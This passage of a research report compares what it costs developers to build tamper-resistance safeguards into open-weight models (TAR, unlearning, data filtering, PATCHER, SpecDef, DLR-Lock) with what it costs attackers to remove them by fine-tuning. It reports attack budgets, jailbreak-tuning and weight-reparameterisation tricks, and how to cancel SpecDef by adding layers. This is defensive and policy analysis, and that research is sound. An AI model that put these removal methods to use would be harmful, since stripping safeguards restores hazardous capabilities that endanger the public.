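| LLMU | 8 billion | 0.47 | 720,000 | Missing | 0.016 | 30 or more | Under 0.0001% | $0.05 |
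| RMU | 8 billion | 0.20 | 720,000 | Missing | 0.39 or less | 0.5 or more | Under 0.0001% | $1.30 or less |
| Circuit breaking | 8 billion | Missing | 720,000 | Missing | 0.13 | Missing | Under 0.0001% | $0.43 |
| TAR, refusals | 8 billion | 9.8 | 720,000 | Missing | 0.13 | 76 or more | Under 0.0001% | $0.43 |
| TAR, hazardous knowledge | 8 billion | 48 | 720,000 | 0.39 | 0.88 | 55 | 0.0001% | $3 |
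| Keyword filter | 6.9 billion | 13 | 31,400† | 12.6 | Missing | 1.1 or less | Over 0.04% | Over $42 |
| Keyword filter and classifier | 6.9 billion | 262† | 31,400† | 12.6 | Missing | 21 or less | Over 0.04% | Over $42 |
| Viral protein filter | 3 billion | Near 0 | 5,700 | 14† | 14–24† | Near 0 | 0.25–0.42% | $47–79† |
| Token removal | 1.8 billion | 81 | 396 | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing |
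| Selective gradient masking | 254 million | 0.28–0.34 | 5.6 | Missing | 0.28 | 1.0–1.2 | 5% | $0.93 |
| Suppression during pretraining | 1 billion | 2.4 | 120 | Missing | 0.013 | 200 | 0.01% | $0.04 |
| UNDO, language test | 100 million | 0.56 | 1.2 | 0.005 | Missing | 114 or less | Over 0.4% | Over $0.01 |

For TAR's knowledge version, the attack counted as successful worked in every run. An attack with half as much compute worked at least once in five tries. The attacks on the two text filters and on UNDO did not reach full recovery, so continuing them to that point by the same method would lower the ratios.

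### Comparing attack and defense compute

Attacks always take much less compute than the defense if pretraining counts as part of the defense. Attackers used at most 5% of the pretraining compute, and that was for a very small model trained on Wikipedia. The defense took 240 to 400 times as much compute as the attack for the protein model, and about 800,000 times as much for TAR. The TAR figure means little, though, because Meta would have pretrained Llama 3 anyway.

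If only the extra compute counts, the ratio of developer to attacker compute depends on the method. The developer uses tens of times more than the attacker for LLMU, both versions of TAR and probably refusal training, and about 200 times more for suppression during pretraining. For gradient masking and the keyword filter, the two use about the same amount. The protein filter takes almost no extra compute to build, so its ratio is the best for the developer. Attacks are therefore "orders of magnitude cheaper" for most methods that change a finished model, but not for filters whose labels take little compute to produce.

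Whatever the ratio, none of the completed attacks in the table cost more than $79.

### More compute for the same method

There is only indirect evidence on the marginal return, which is the percentage rise in attacker compute for each extra 1% of defender compute. No published experiment reports how much compute an attacker needs to undo the same safeguard method at two levels of defender compute.

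The most useful new results come from *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), which presents PATCHER, a form of adversarial training for refusals. While TAR simulates a new attack before every change to the model, PATCHER simulates one 300-step attack and records how much the attack changed each weight. It then trains the model for 1,000 steps to refuse harmful requests both with and without those changes applied. The cycle repeats 15 times, with each new attack simulated on the newly trained model.

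Simulating longer attacks takes much less extra compute when each attack is reused. Lengthening every simulated attack by one step adds 750 steps to TAR's training but only 15 to PATCHER's. An attacker who trains for one more step has to run only that step.

On a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, PATCHER gave little protection when the simulated attacks had 50 steps. Protection improved quickly up to 300 steps and more slowly after that. Going from 50 to 300 steps took only 12% more total training compute (author's own arithmetic, counting each defensive step as two passes through the model).

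Simulating attacks more often also helped at first. The table shows the share of harmful requests that succeeded after a 2,000-step attack, on three sets of requests:

| Defensive steps per simulated attack | Relative training compute | AdvBench | BeaverTails | HEx-PHI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 18.2% | 18.1% | 26.5% | 20.9% |
| 500 | 1.13 | 11.0% | 12.5% | 18.8% | 14.1% |
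| 200 | 1.52 | 8.8% | 13.9% | 16.6% | 13.1% |

The author calculated the relative compute and the averages, assuming 15,000 defensive steps in every case. The first 13% of extra compute cut the average success rate by almost seven points. The next 35% cut it by one point, which could easily be chance. These rates are for an attack of fixed length, so they don't measure how much longer an attacker would have to train to get the same result.

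The paper also has a mathematical argument for longer simulations. The developer wants to change the weights in the direction that would make the model safer after the real attack, but can only calculate that direction for the simulated one. The paper derives an upper limit on the relative error, σ:

σ ≤ η × [M₋ × T_test + M₊ × G × (T_test − T_train)] + smaller terms

Here η is the learning rate, T_test is the number of steps in the real attack and T_train is the number in the simulated one. M₋ and M₊ describe how quickly the attacker's and defender's gradients change as the weights move, and G limits the size of the attacker's gradient relative to the defender's. Lengthening the simulation shrinks the second term, which disappears when the two attacks are equally long. The first term keeps growing with the length of the real attack. The assurance therefore weakens as the attacker trains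 for longer, even if the developer lengthens the simulation to match, though this doesn't prove that a long attack must succeed.

Extra spending on filtering buys even less. Adding the classifier of O'Brien and colleagues made filtering about 20 times as expensive as using keywords alone, but didn't keep out noticeably more hazardous knowledge. In the protein study by Maiwald and colleagues, the broadest filter removed 42 times as many database entries as the narrowest, but at 650 million parameters it added only 1.6 times as much error on viral proteins (0.161 compared with 0.102). That error measures how much the model failed to learn, which doesn't establish what an attacker would have to spend to teach it.

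*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* varied defender compute most systematically, but its attacks were too short to reveal whether each extra unit adds more than one unit to the compute an attacker needs. TAR, UNDO and PATCHER all benefit from extra compute, but nobody has shown that the attacker's effort rises in proportion.

### Spending more or intervening earlier

Among methods that change a finished model, training time is a poor guide to robustness. The PATCHER paper compared five of them on the same Qwen model with the same 2,000-step attack:

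| Method | Training time | Harmful AdvBench requests that succeeded after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 1.00 hour | 56.0% |
| Vaccine | 1.33 hours | 72.6% |
| PATCHER | 2.25 hours | 18.2% |
| TAR | 2.50 hours | 91.2% |
| Booster | 3.32 hours | 57.4% |

Vaccine disturbs a model's activations while training it to refuse, and Booster penalizes the progress of a single simulated attack step. Both took longer than ordinary refusal training and did no better. PATCHER's own developers ran this comparison and adjusted TAR's training to fit the other methods' budget, so TAR might do better with its usual settings.

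Spending more after pretraining can still raise the attacker's cost. TAR's knowledge version took about 100 times as much compute as LLMU, and the attack that reliably undid it took 55 times as much compute as the attack on LLMU. If the two were versions of one method, the marginal return would be 0.87 (author's own arithmetic). In dollars, though, the attacker's cost rose only from five cents to three dollars.

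Intervening earlier has done far more to increase the work attackers must do. The keyword filter used about a quarter of TAR's compute on a model of similar size and withstood an attack 14 times as large as the one that undid TAR (author's own arithmetic). The two studies used different tests of recovery, so the exact factor is uncertain. Shilov and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing methods on the same small model. Relearning biology took seven times as many tokens after filtering as after RMU, even though filtering added almost no compute.

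Glarou and Jaggi's results fit this pattern. Recovering medical knowledge took 14 times as many tokens when it had been suppressed during pretraining as when it had been suppressed afterward with RMU (author's arithmetic). Suppression during pretraining probably took more compute too, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing.

A developer can make up for adding safeguards late, but doing so takes a lot of compute. At its strongest setting, UNDO needs 60% to 80% of the training steps that retraining would take, whereas O'Brien and colleagues' filter added 0.83% to pretraining compute. Casper and colleagues suggest that training for tamper resistance much longer, or during pretraining, might give stronger protection. They also think it possible that no method applied after pretraining can deeply remove some kinds of knowledge.

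### Why the attacker has the easier task

The developer has to finish the safeguard before release, and the attacker decides afterward how long to train. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, argue that a developer therefore can't win by out-training the attacker. They surveyed fifteen recent defenses and found that each relies on a limited version of the attack, such as a small change to the weights or a short simulated run. Nothing maintains the protection once an attacker trains the model past those limits.

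To test this, they applied six of the defenses to four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and attacked each at three learning rates. Each attack trained the model for three passes over 9,000 harmful examples, or 3,375 steps. Each run would cost about $2 if the examples averaged 500 tokens (author's own arithmetic). All 72 runs on defended models left the model more harmful than at release, by an average of 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. For Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, the defended models ended between 0.515 and 0.527, while the undefended one reached 0.528.

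One defense, VAA, held on one model, Zephyr-7B. VAA trains a model to stay safe when its weights change slightly, and it kept Zephyr-7B's harmfulness at or below 0.069 throughout the attack. But the protected model scored only 0.425 on general ability before the attack, compared with 0.664 for the original. Zloczower and colleagues acknowledge that a longer attack might have broken the defense.

Both the developer and the attacker need the model to stay useful, but this constrains the developer more. A safeguard has to leave the model good at everything its users want, while an attacker can accept some damage as long as the model still does the one thing they need. In some of the 72 runs, harmfulness rose only as general ability fell, and someone with a narrow goal may accept that loss.

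The attacker also needs just one method that works. If a defense stops 95% of attack settings and each attempt succeeds or fails independently, someone who tries 40 settings will break it 87% of the time (1 − 0.95⁴⁰ = 0.87, author's own arithmetic). With PATCHER, changing one routine training setting raised the overall success rate from about 21% to 44.9% without a longer attack. Without using any training compute, Kuo and colleagues weakened both TAR and SEAM, a defense designed to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model.

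Data requirements add to the imbalance between defender and attacker, because a filter has to catch nearly all the relevant material in the pretraining corpus, while an attacker needs only a small, concentrated collection of it.

### Claimed and retested resistance

Many defenses turn out to be less resistant than their papers claim when someone else tests them. Casper and colleagues observe that papers often report defenses withstanding thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples, while in outside retests the best methods withstand several hundred training steps. Some of this gap comes from the units, because 500 steps with batches of 64 process 32,000 examples. But the correction to TAR's figure was a tenfold drop in the same unit, from 5,000 steps to about 500.

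The choice of judge can matter as much as the choice of attack. The PATCHER paper used a language model, Qwen3-Max, to decide which answers were harmful. By that measure, the average attack success rate was 30 percentage points lower against PATCHER than against ordinary refusal training. When the researchers had four other language models judge the answers, PATCHER still did better every time, but by only 3 to 6 points (author's calculation from the published averages).

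In TamperBench, the broadest retest, Hossain and colleagues tuned nine attacks to each of 21 models and broke the safeguards of all of them. The attacks include harmless fine-tuning, several kinds of harmful fine-tuning and direct changes to activations. Jailbreak-tuning, which combines harmful fine-tuning with prompts designed to get around refusals, was the most effective attack on 14 of the models.

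Five of those models were defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with weights from the defenses' developers. TAR lowered the worst-case harmfulness score the most, from 0.88 to 0.76. But before any attack, it scored only about 0.18 on a general knowledge test, compared with 0.45 for the original model. Some of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers.

The team itself then installed seven defenses on each of three models. On two of the models, four of the defenses, including Booster, left average harmfulness after malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended level. Two other defenses cut the Llama models' knowledge scores from between 0.38 and 0.46 to between 0.07 and 0.09, and the models were still harmful after being attacked.

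Hossain's team also tested whether extra effort by the defender would help. They searched for the settings of Booster and a version of TAR that worked best against a weak attack of at most 64 steps, with only 2% harmful data. The search helped only against that kind of attack. On Qwen3-8B, it lowered Booster's harmfulness score after the weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Against a full-strength attack, every version of both defenses still scored at least 0.82.

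These results cover refusals, mostly in models with up to 8 billion parameters. In preliminary runs, models with 32 and 70 billion parameters were about as easy to tamper with. TamperBench hasn't tested data filtering, so its results aren't evidence against that approach.

### Whether removing information can guarantee resistance

Tests can only rule out the attacks that someone has tried. A certificate would go further by proving that no attack in a stated family can succeed in fewer than a certain number of updates. Rosati and colleagues define it as a lower limit:

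B(γ(θ)) ≤ recovery time of the fastest attack in the family

Here θ is the released weights, γ is some property of them and B is the guaranteed number of updates. An obvious choice for γ is how much information about the hazardous material remains in the weights. The paper measures this as mutual information, which is zero when two things are statistically independent. If a model contains no such information, it seems an attacker should need a long time to put it back.

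The paper proves that low mutual information between a model's output and the correct answer, even zero, does not guarantee that an attacker will need more than one update. Its example is a model with a single adjustable number, a. The input x is either +1 or −1, the correct answer is x, and the model outputs a × x. The developer releases it with a = 0, so the output is always zero and carries no information about the answer. The attacker's loss is ½(a − 1)², whose slope at a = 0 is −1. One update with a step size of 1 therefore moves a to 1, and the model is then always right.

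A guarantee of tamper resistance has to cover how a model will learn as well as what it knows. For example, a model might have two adjustable numbers, a and b, and output a × b × x. If it is released with a = 0 and b = 1, or with both at zero, the output is always zero, and the two releases contain equally little information. An attacker using gradient descent can restore the first release in one update but will never make progress on the second, because its slope is zero with respect to both numbers.

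Rosati's team accepts that filtering can still slow attacks in practice. The team's result rules out only a guarantee that relies on removed information alone.

Attack preparation matters because different sets of weights can produce exactly the same outputs yet learn at different speeds. An attacker can switch to a faster set before the first update. On the keyword-filtered model of O'Brien and colleagues, this preparation took one pass over some of the weights and no data. Rosati's team then trained each model on biology questions for 293 updates:

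| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, with preparation | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |

Preparation erased the filter's advantage on the training questions and closed about 59% of the gap on new ones (author's own arithmetic). The paper calls the filter's apparent resistance an artifact of how the weights represent the model. That seems too strong, since a six-point gap remained on new questions. But with three runs per model and a spread of up to five points, that gap could be partly noise.

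In another test, on a small BERT model that had gone through unlearning, preparation cut recovery from 280 steps to 25. A guarantee of "at least 200 steps" that held only for the original weights would have been worthless. Counting updates alone can mislead in the other direction too, because an attacker could do expensive computation in advance and then need only a few updates. A guarantee about compute has to cover the total:

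attack compute = preparation + updates × compute per update

### Failed runs, data and expertise

Most of the attack costs in the comparison table are for a single successful run by someone who already knows what to do. Searching for good settings costs more. Trying 40 settings of a 43-cent attack takes 5.2 exaFLOPs and $17 (author's own arithmetic), which is 40 times the cost of one run but still a small sum. Zloczower and colleagues didn't even adapt the attack to the defenses in their 72 runs.

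For some safeguards, collecting data could cost an attacker far more than computing. Removing refusals takes a few dozen examples or fewer, and the viral proteins that undo the protein filter are in a public database. But restoring filtered technical knowledge requires thousands of specialist documents, which O'Brien and colleagues estimate could cost tens of thousands of dollars to assemble. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether this would be a meaningful obstacle. Apart from the cost of data, a safeguard that resists thousands of training steps may delay an attacker by only minutes and cost them tens of dollars.

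Expertise is probably the largest cost of a first attempt. A week of an engineer's time at an assumed $100 an hour comes to $4,000, about 50 times the cost of the most expensive completed attack in the table (author's own illustration). With that added, LLMU costs $4,000 to undo and the protein filter about $4,080, so the total costs are almost the same despite the differences in compute. That cost may not deter the highly motivated malicious actors whom the *International AI Safety Report 2026* names as a concern.

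AI coding agents reduce this cost because fine-tuning a model is mostly ordinary software work. An agent can set up the training code, fix errors and search for good settings. Nobody appears to have measured how much expert time this saves. If agents save most of it, the remaining costs are computing and data. Agents can also help find public documents, but judging whether a technical collection is accurate and complete still takes subject knowledge. Agents also can't download data that its owners keep private.

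## What a favorable balance would require

A developer mainly needs to know whether a dangerous person can afford to remove the safeguard, and the compute ratio only shows how much one side spends relative to the other. A safeguard that costs $1 million to build and $100,000 to remove has a ratio of 10, which looks poor, but it stops everyone with less than $100,000. The viral protein filter has a ratio near zero, but removing it costs at most $79.

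### The conditions

Six quantities matter:

- R: the cost of the cheapest way to restore the capability, including failed runs, data and expertise
- B: the largest budget among the attackers the developer wants to stop
- U: the cost of getting a comparable unprotected model some other way
- D: the developer's extra spending on the safeguard
- Q: the value lost because the model is worse or harder to adapt
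- V: the value of the harm that the safeguard prevents

The balance is favorable if

R > B, U > B and D + Q < V

The first two conditions amount to min(R, U) > B. Once R exceeds U, strengthening the safeguard further achieves nothing, because the attacker will get the other model instead.

A favorable balance does not require the attacker to pay more than the developer loses (R > D + Q), because the developer pays once per release and may have thousands of times the attacker's budget. Comparing the two costs does help estimate how much protection a given budget buys. Removing TAR's protection of hazardous knowledge costs about $3, and installing it costs about 55 times as much. If that ratio held at any scale, a safeguard that cost $10,000 to remove would cost $550,000 to install. With the marginal return of 0.87 estimated from LLMU and TAR, it would cost about $1.8 million. Both figures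 are this report's own calculations and are only illustrative, because they extrapolate far beyond the evidence.

A large AI company could afford either sum. It would be much less willing to release a model that had lost most of its ability in mathematics, as the TAR model did. For methods like TAR, Q is a bigger obstacle than D.

### The ceiling set by pretraining

Nobody will pay more to repair a protected model than to train an equivalent one. Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues (2026), in *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation*, a paper from Apple, build this limit into their assumptions about the attacker:

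attacker's budget ≪ min(cost of pretraining, cost of distillation)

An attacker can also use distillation, which means training a new model on the protected model's outputs without touching its weights. The researchers consider the two costs to be of the same order and state that no defense can withstand an attacker who can pay either. But distillation copies only what the outputs reveal, so it wouldn't restore knowledge that a filter kept out.

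The ceiling is low for the models in the filtering studies. At the prices used so far, pretraining costs about $19,000 for the 3-billion-parameter protein model and about $62,500 for the 6.9-billion-parameter language model. Paying for data and engineers would add to both figures.

The most compute a safeguard can force an attacker to use is probably lower still, because an attacker who starts from a filtered model only has to add one subject. The most compute-intensive completed attack on a protein model used 0.42% of pretraining compute. No known safeguard makes an attacker repeat the rest of pretraining, and it is hard to see how one could while leaving the model useful. The attacker may also be satisfied with a smaller model that does one thing well.

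The cheapest alternative is often to download another developer's model. If a comparable model is available without the filter, U falls to almost nothing, however much the first developer spent. Because U depends on what all the other developers release, one company can raise R on its own but not U.

### When one person removes the safeguard for everyone

If a safeguard costs $10,000 to remove, a thousand attackers who each remove it themselves would pay $10 million in total. If one of them publishes the modified model, the others only have to download it, and the total falls to about $10,000. The first condition then has to hold for the richest person willing to remove the safeguard and share the result, rather than for a typical attacker. That person need not intend any harm, since hobbyists and at least one startup already publish models without refusals.

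A higher price still helps, because fewer people could then remove the safeguards. Suppose 1,000 people can afford the removal and each has a 0.1% chance per year of doing it and publishing the result. The chance that at least one does so in a given year is about 63%. If a higher price leaves only 100 such people, the chance falls to about 10% (author's own arithmetic, with invented numbers, assuming they act independently).

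*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written by the social enterprise Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai, also warns that a single modified copy can reach many users. But it argues that the risk from the largest models is concentrated among well-resourced actors, because running and fine-tuning these models takes substantial compute and expertise. Someone who downloads a modified copy doesn't have to fine-tune the model but still needs the resources to run it.

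People may also share models with restored knowledge less widely than models with their refusals removed. Many people want a chatbot that never refuses, while someone who has restored a model's knowledge of virology in order to build a weapon has good reason to keep that model secret.

### How fast the price of removal falls

Attackers can also wait for computing to get cheaper. A simple model posted on a web forum in 2026 estimates how much this matters. If costs fall by a factor d each year, a safeguard that has to stay above an attacker's budget for t years must satisfy

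removal cost today > budget × dᵗ

The forum model uses a d of 1.4 for improvements in chips alone, and 4.2 if better algorithms also cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of three each year. It sets the budget at $10,000 and the period at three years, to allow time to build other defenses.

Newer data suggest chips are improving slightly faster. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that performance per dollar grows by 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%.

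| What gets cheaper | Yearly factor | Factor over three years | Removal cost needed today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, forum model | 1.4 | 2.7 | $27,000 |
| Chips, Epoch AI | 1.49 | 3.3 | $33,000 |
| Chips and algorithms, forum model | 4.2 | 74 | $741,000 |
| Chips and algorithms, with the newer chip estimate | 4.47 | 89 | $893,000 |

The author calculated the last two columns. The forum post rounds the third result to about $700,000. The newer chip estimate makes little difference.

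*The Price of Progress* (2025) found a steeper decline, with the price of a given benchmark performance falling by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. At that rate, a safeguard would need to cost between $1.25 million and $10 million to remove today (this report's arithmetic). But the study measured the price of using models, which also depends on competition between suppliers, so its figures are a poor guide to the cost of fine-tuning.

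The factor of three for algorithms is the weakest input. It describes how much less compute developers need to pretrain new models. Someone attacking an old model can't benefit from better designs or pretraining runs but can benefit from better attacks, which may improve faster. By Volkov's estimates, the computing time needed to remove refusals fell by a factor of more than 4.2 a year between 2022 and 2024. Nobody has published a similar series for restoring filtered knowledge.

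The factor of three applies more directly to U, the cost of an alternative. The forum post estimates that training Evo 2, whose largest version has 40 billion parameters, cost about $10 million. If the cost of training an equivalent model fell by a factor of 4.2 each year, it would drop below $100,000 after 3.2 years and below $10,000 after 4.8 (this report's calculation; the post gives about four and six years). With cheaper chips alone, the cost would take almost 14 years to fall to $100,000. If the faster rate continues, even a perfect safeguard, one as expensive to remove as the model was to train, would be a modest barrier within five years.

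Cheaper chips don't change the compute ratio, because building the safeguard and removing it each take as many FLOPs as before. A developer could report the same ratio every year while a growing number of people could afford to remove the safeguard.

### Whether larger models make up the difference

A safeguard that is cheap to remove from a small model might be expensive to remove from a large one. The forum model represents this with a power law:

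C = C₀ × (N ÷ N₀)ᵏ

Here C is the removal cost for a model with N parameters, and C₀ is the known cost for a model with N₀ parameters, set at 7 billion. The exponent k is the growth exponent used earlier for the protein models, applied to cost. The table shows the k needed to stay above $10,000 for three years:

| Removal cost at 7 billion parameters | 70 billion, chips only | 70 billion, chips and algorithms | 700 billion, chips only | 700 billion, chips and algorithms |
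|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 2.7 | 4.2 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| $200 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| $1,000 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| $10,000 | 0.4 | 1.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The author calculated these figures using yearly factors of 1.4 and 4.2. The forum post starts from $200, its estimate of the cost of the attack by O'Brien and colleagues on their filtered model. Maiwald and colleagues give a more plausible estimate of about $50, so the first row is the relevant one.

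The forum post had no measured value for k, the exponent relating removal cost to model size, but protein models now provide one. Between 150 million and 3 billion parameters, the compute needed to restore viral language modeling grew as parameter count to the power of 1.2 to 1.5 (this report's calculation from the ranges that Maiwald and colleagues give), though growth may have been slower among the largest models. Starting from $50 at 7 billion parameters, those exponents imply a removal cost of $800 to $1,600 at 70 billion and $12,600 to $50,000 at 700 billion.

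The larger model would stay out of reach of a $10,000 budget for eight months to almost five years after its release if only chips improve, and for two to thirteen months if algorithms improve too (author's own arithmetic). These estimates extrapolate from small protein models to a language model more than 200 times as large, so the true figures could be very different. The $50 starting point is also uncertain.

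### Why safeguards don't scale like encryption

Encryption gives the defender an enormous advantage. Adding one bit to a secret key doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try. If no shortcut exists, going from 128 to 256 bits multiplies the attacker's work by about 10³⁸, while the legitimate user's computer does only slightly more work.

Encryption's advantage comes from the key, which the user has and the attacker doesn't. An open-weight model has to work for anyone who downloads it, so the attacker has everything needed to run it. Sakamoto and colleagues apply the standard cryptographic principle that a defense should hold even if the attacker knows exactly how it works. They allow the developer some secrets, such as how it arrived at the weights, but the weights are public.

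Some researchers have sought a similar advantage by making a model easy to run but slow to train. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called SpecDef (spectral deformation) that takes almost no resources to install. The paper also proves that a determined attacker can overcome it.

SpecDef relies on the fact that fine-tuning has to take small steps where the loss, the error that training tries to reduce, curves sharply. If the steps are too large, the model's error grows instead of shrinking. For the best standard method, the number of steps that guarantees success is

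steps ≥ √(2 × L × d² ÷ ε) − 1

where L is a limit on the curvature, d is the distance from the current weights to the desired ones, and ε is the remaining error that the attacker will accept. Making L 10,000 times as large makes the guarantee 100 times as long (author's own arithmetic). In practice, the required steps can become so small that the computer's rounding erases them.

SpecDef increases the curvature by changing the singular values of a few weight matrices. A singular value measures how much a matrix stretches its input in a particular direction. SpecDef multiplies the largest singular values by a factor α, then inserts a layer that shrinks the same directions by the same factor. The two changes cancel, so the model gives the same answers, but training becomes unstable.

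Applying the safeguard to a model with 20 billion parameters takes under 15 seconds, or less than two cents of GPU time (author's calculation, assuming one H100 at $4 an hour). Benchmark scores changed by at most one point, even with α at a billion. On Llama-3.1-8B with α at 10,000, training collapsed within about ten steps at every learning rate tried.

The ten earlier defenses in the comparison all failed at one or more learning rates. A TAR model passed 60% on the WMDP biology questions after 66 training steps, and the keyword-filtered model of O'Brien and colleagues did so after about 126. These models may have partly been learning how to answer the test, since an unprotected Llama model also started at only 48% and needed 10 to 93 steps to pass 60%.

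These results assume an attacker who fine-tunes the model as published. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who understands SpecDef can cancel its changes. They also prove a limit that covers better-hidden versions. If the largest singular value is M, an attacker who makes the model k times as large can reduce that value to M^(1/k). If training works whenever the value is below some level s, the attacker needs

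k ≥ ln M ÷ ln s

The number of layers an attacker must add, k, therefore rises only with the logarithm of the defender's setting. If s is 500, the attacker needs k = 2 for M = 10⁵, k = 3 for 10⁶ and k = 4 for 10⁹ (this report's arithmetic, rounded up). This matches an experiment in which Rosati and colleagues protected a single layer and then restored training by adding one, two or three layers. If the defender multiplies α by 10,000, the attacker needs only two more layers, whereas in encryption the attacker's work grows exponentially with the length of the key.

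Undoing SpecDef takes more computing resources when it protects every layer. On a model with 360 million parameters, undoing the strongest version required ten times as many parameters, and each training step took 7.5 seconds instead of 2.7. But removing that model's refusals had taken only ten steps in the first place.

Rosati's team distinguishes safety, which means preventing accidents, from security against a deliberate attacker. SpecDef could stop an ordinary user from accidentally weakening a model's refusals, but it does this by blocking all fine-tuning, including useful fine-tuning. The team says that even a large training cost would deter only deliberate attackers with little skill or money. It recommends research on approaches closer to cryptography, such as hardware that verifies what software it is running.

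### Making training itself more expensive

Sakamoto and colleagues try to avoid this weakness by changing the structure of the model. Their method, DLR-Lock, replaces one component of each layer with a chain of about 145 very thin layers that computes almost the same function. Someone running the model can discard each intermediate result immediately. Someone training it has to store those results or compute them again. They define the strength of a lock by a factor κ:

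cost of adapting the locked model ≥ κ × cost of adapting the original

In the main test, on a model with 600 million parameters, reaching the locked model's best result took at least 6.4 times as much compute as reaching the same result on the original. The locked model never matched the original's best result. Multiplying the cost of an attack by 6.4 would raise the 43-cent attack on refusals to $2.75 and the $50 attack on filtered knowledge to $320. Raising the $50 attack to $10,000 would take a factor of 200 (author's own arithmetic). A lock is therefore more useful on top of a filter than on its own.

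The lock lowered the model's average score on seven benchmarks by about three points (author's own calculation). With the lock, a version of the model with 8 billion parameters took 22% longer to read prompts of 32,768 tokens and 135% longer to read prompts of 1,024 tokens. Less extreme versions of the lock are faster but should also be weaker.

Harmless users pay the higher training cost too. If 10,000 people each planned a $50 fine-tuning run, multiplying the cost by 6.4 would add $2.7 million to their total bill (author's own arithmetic, with an invented number of users). This added cost belongs in Q, and it could easily exceed what the developer spent on the safeguard.

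An attacker can also convert the locked model back into an ordinary one. Sakamoto and colleagues found that this costs about as much as installing the lock, and more if the attacker lacks data similar to the developer's. Installation took roughly 14 exaFLOPs, or $45 (author's own estimate, at the usual utilization and eight operations per parameter per token). Here the ratio of installation cost to removal cost is close to one, but the protection lasts only until someone publishes an unlocked copy, which everyone else can then fine-tune at the original price.

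Two papers from November 2026 report similar limits for immunization, which tries to give a model starting weights from which harmful training makes little progress. The method in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* slowed harmful fine-tuning of Llama-2-7B, but harmfulness still rose when the attacker trained more aggressively or for longer. Under the strongest attacks, models protected with TAR and RepNoise reached similar levels of harmfulness. *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* tested image models and found that protection weakened when the attacker changed a routine training setting. In one case, an image generator regained the artistic style that the defense was supposed to block.

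### Compute thresholds in law

Lawmakers have also had to decide how much fine-tuning shifts responsibility for a model away from its original developer. The thresholds they set are far above the cost of removing any safeguard in the comparison table.

The California Legislature's *SB 1047* would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. Anyone who fine-tuned such a model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of over $10 million, would have created a new covered model and taken on a developer's duties. Below that threshold, the original developer would have had to take reasonable care to prevent modified copies from causing mass casualties or similar harm. Developers would also have had to consider modifications, including the removal of safeguards, in their tests. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024, according to CalMatters'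 *SB 1047* (2024).

The bill repeats the $10 million condition in its definition of a modified copy, so a literal reading would exclude a copy that someone fine-tuned for $80. That would leave cheap tampering outside the rule, so the drafters probably meant the price to describe the threshold.

The European Union sets its threshold relative to the compute used to train the original model. In its guidelines on general-purpose AI models, the European Commission (2025) treats someone who modifies a model as its provider, with legal duties of their own, if the modification uses more than a third of that compute. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original training compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models that pose systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes exceeding the threshold as exceptional.

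| Threshold | ExaFLOPs | Attack for comparison | How many times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SB 1047*, fine-tuning | 30 million | 24 exaFLOPs, protein filter | 1.25 million |
| EU guideline, applied to Llama 3 8B | 240,000 | 0.88 exaFLOPs, TAR | 270,000 |

The author calculated these figures from the Llama 3 pretraining estimate in the previous section. Both rules determine who has to document a modified model and manage its risks, and neither is meant to detect tampering. A rule that covered every run of a few exaFLOPs would apply to many hobbyists and small companies.

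The European Commission's technical reason for its relative threshold is that the same modification takes more compute on a model with more parameters. That is true, but pretraining compute also grows with the amount of training text. If two models are the same size and one was trained on ten times as much text, its threshold is ten times as high, although fine-tuning either on the same data takes the same compute. The guideline also assumes that a modification below the threshold is unlikely to change a model's risk significantly, but removing a safeguard can change it significantly with less than a thousandth of a percent of the original compute.

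### Is a modest barrier worth building?

The forum paper *Investing in Robust Safety Mechanisms is critical for reducing Systemic Risks* argues that developers shouldn't give up on safeguards just because attackers can remove them, since research can make removal more expensive. It relies partly on TAR's results for refusals, which turned out to be weak, but its general argument doesn't depend on TAR. Raising the cost of removal from R₁ to R₂ stops the attackers whose budgets lie between the two. Many individuals who could pay $80, for example, couldn't pay $10,000.

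Even a weak safeguard can prevent accidents and stop people who would misuse a model on impulse but wouldn't spend a weekend learning to modify it. A barrier that lasts a year also gives others a year to fix vulnerable software or improve screening for dangerous DNA orders. The case for modest barriers is strongest for data filtering, which adds less than 1% to training compute and hardly affects general ability. When D and Q are that small, V doesn't have to be large for the balance to be favorable.

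The case is weaker for biological weapons than the price comparison suggests. Someone who can pay for a laboratory, materials and skilled staff is unlikely to give up over another $10,000 of computing. The added cost matters more for attacks that require little besides a computer, such as fraud or simple hacking. But filtering is harder to apply there, because much of the relevant knowledge also makes a model good at ordinary programming.

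One commenter on the forum paper doubted that any such barrier could survive once people run open-weight models as agents. The models' owners can change the weights and the surrounding software, and the agents can search the internet for whatever the developer left out of the training data. Another commenter warned that calling tamper resistance "promising" could make policymakers too optimistic about having it ready in time.

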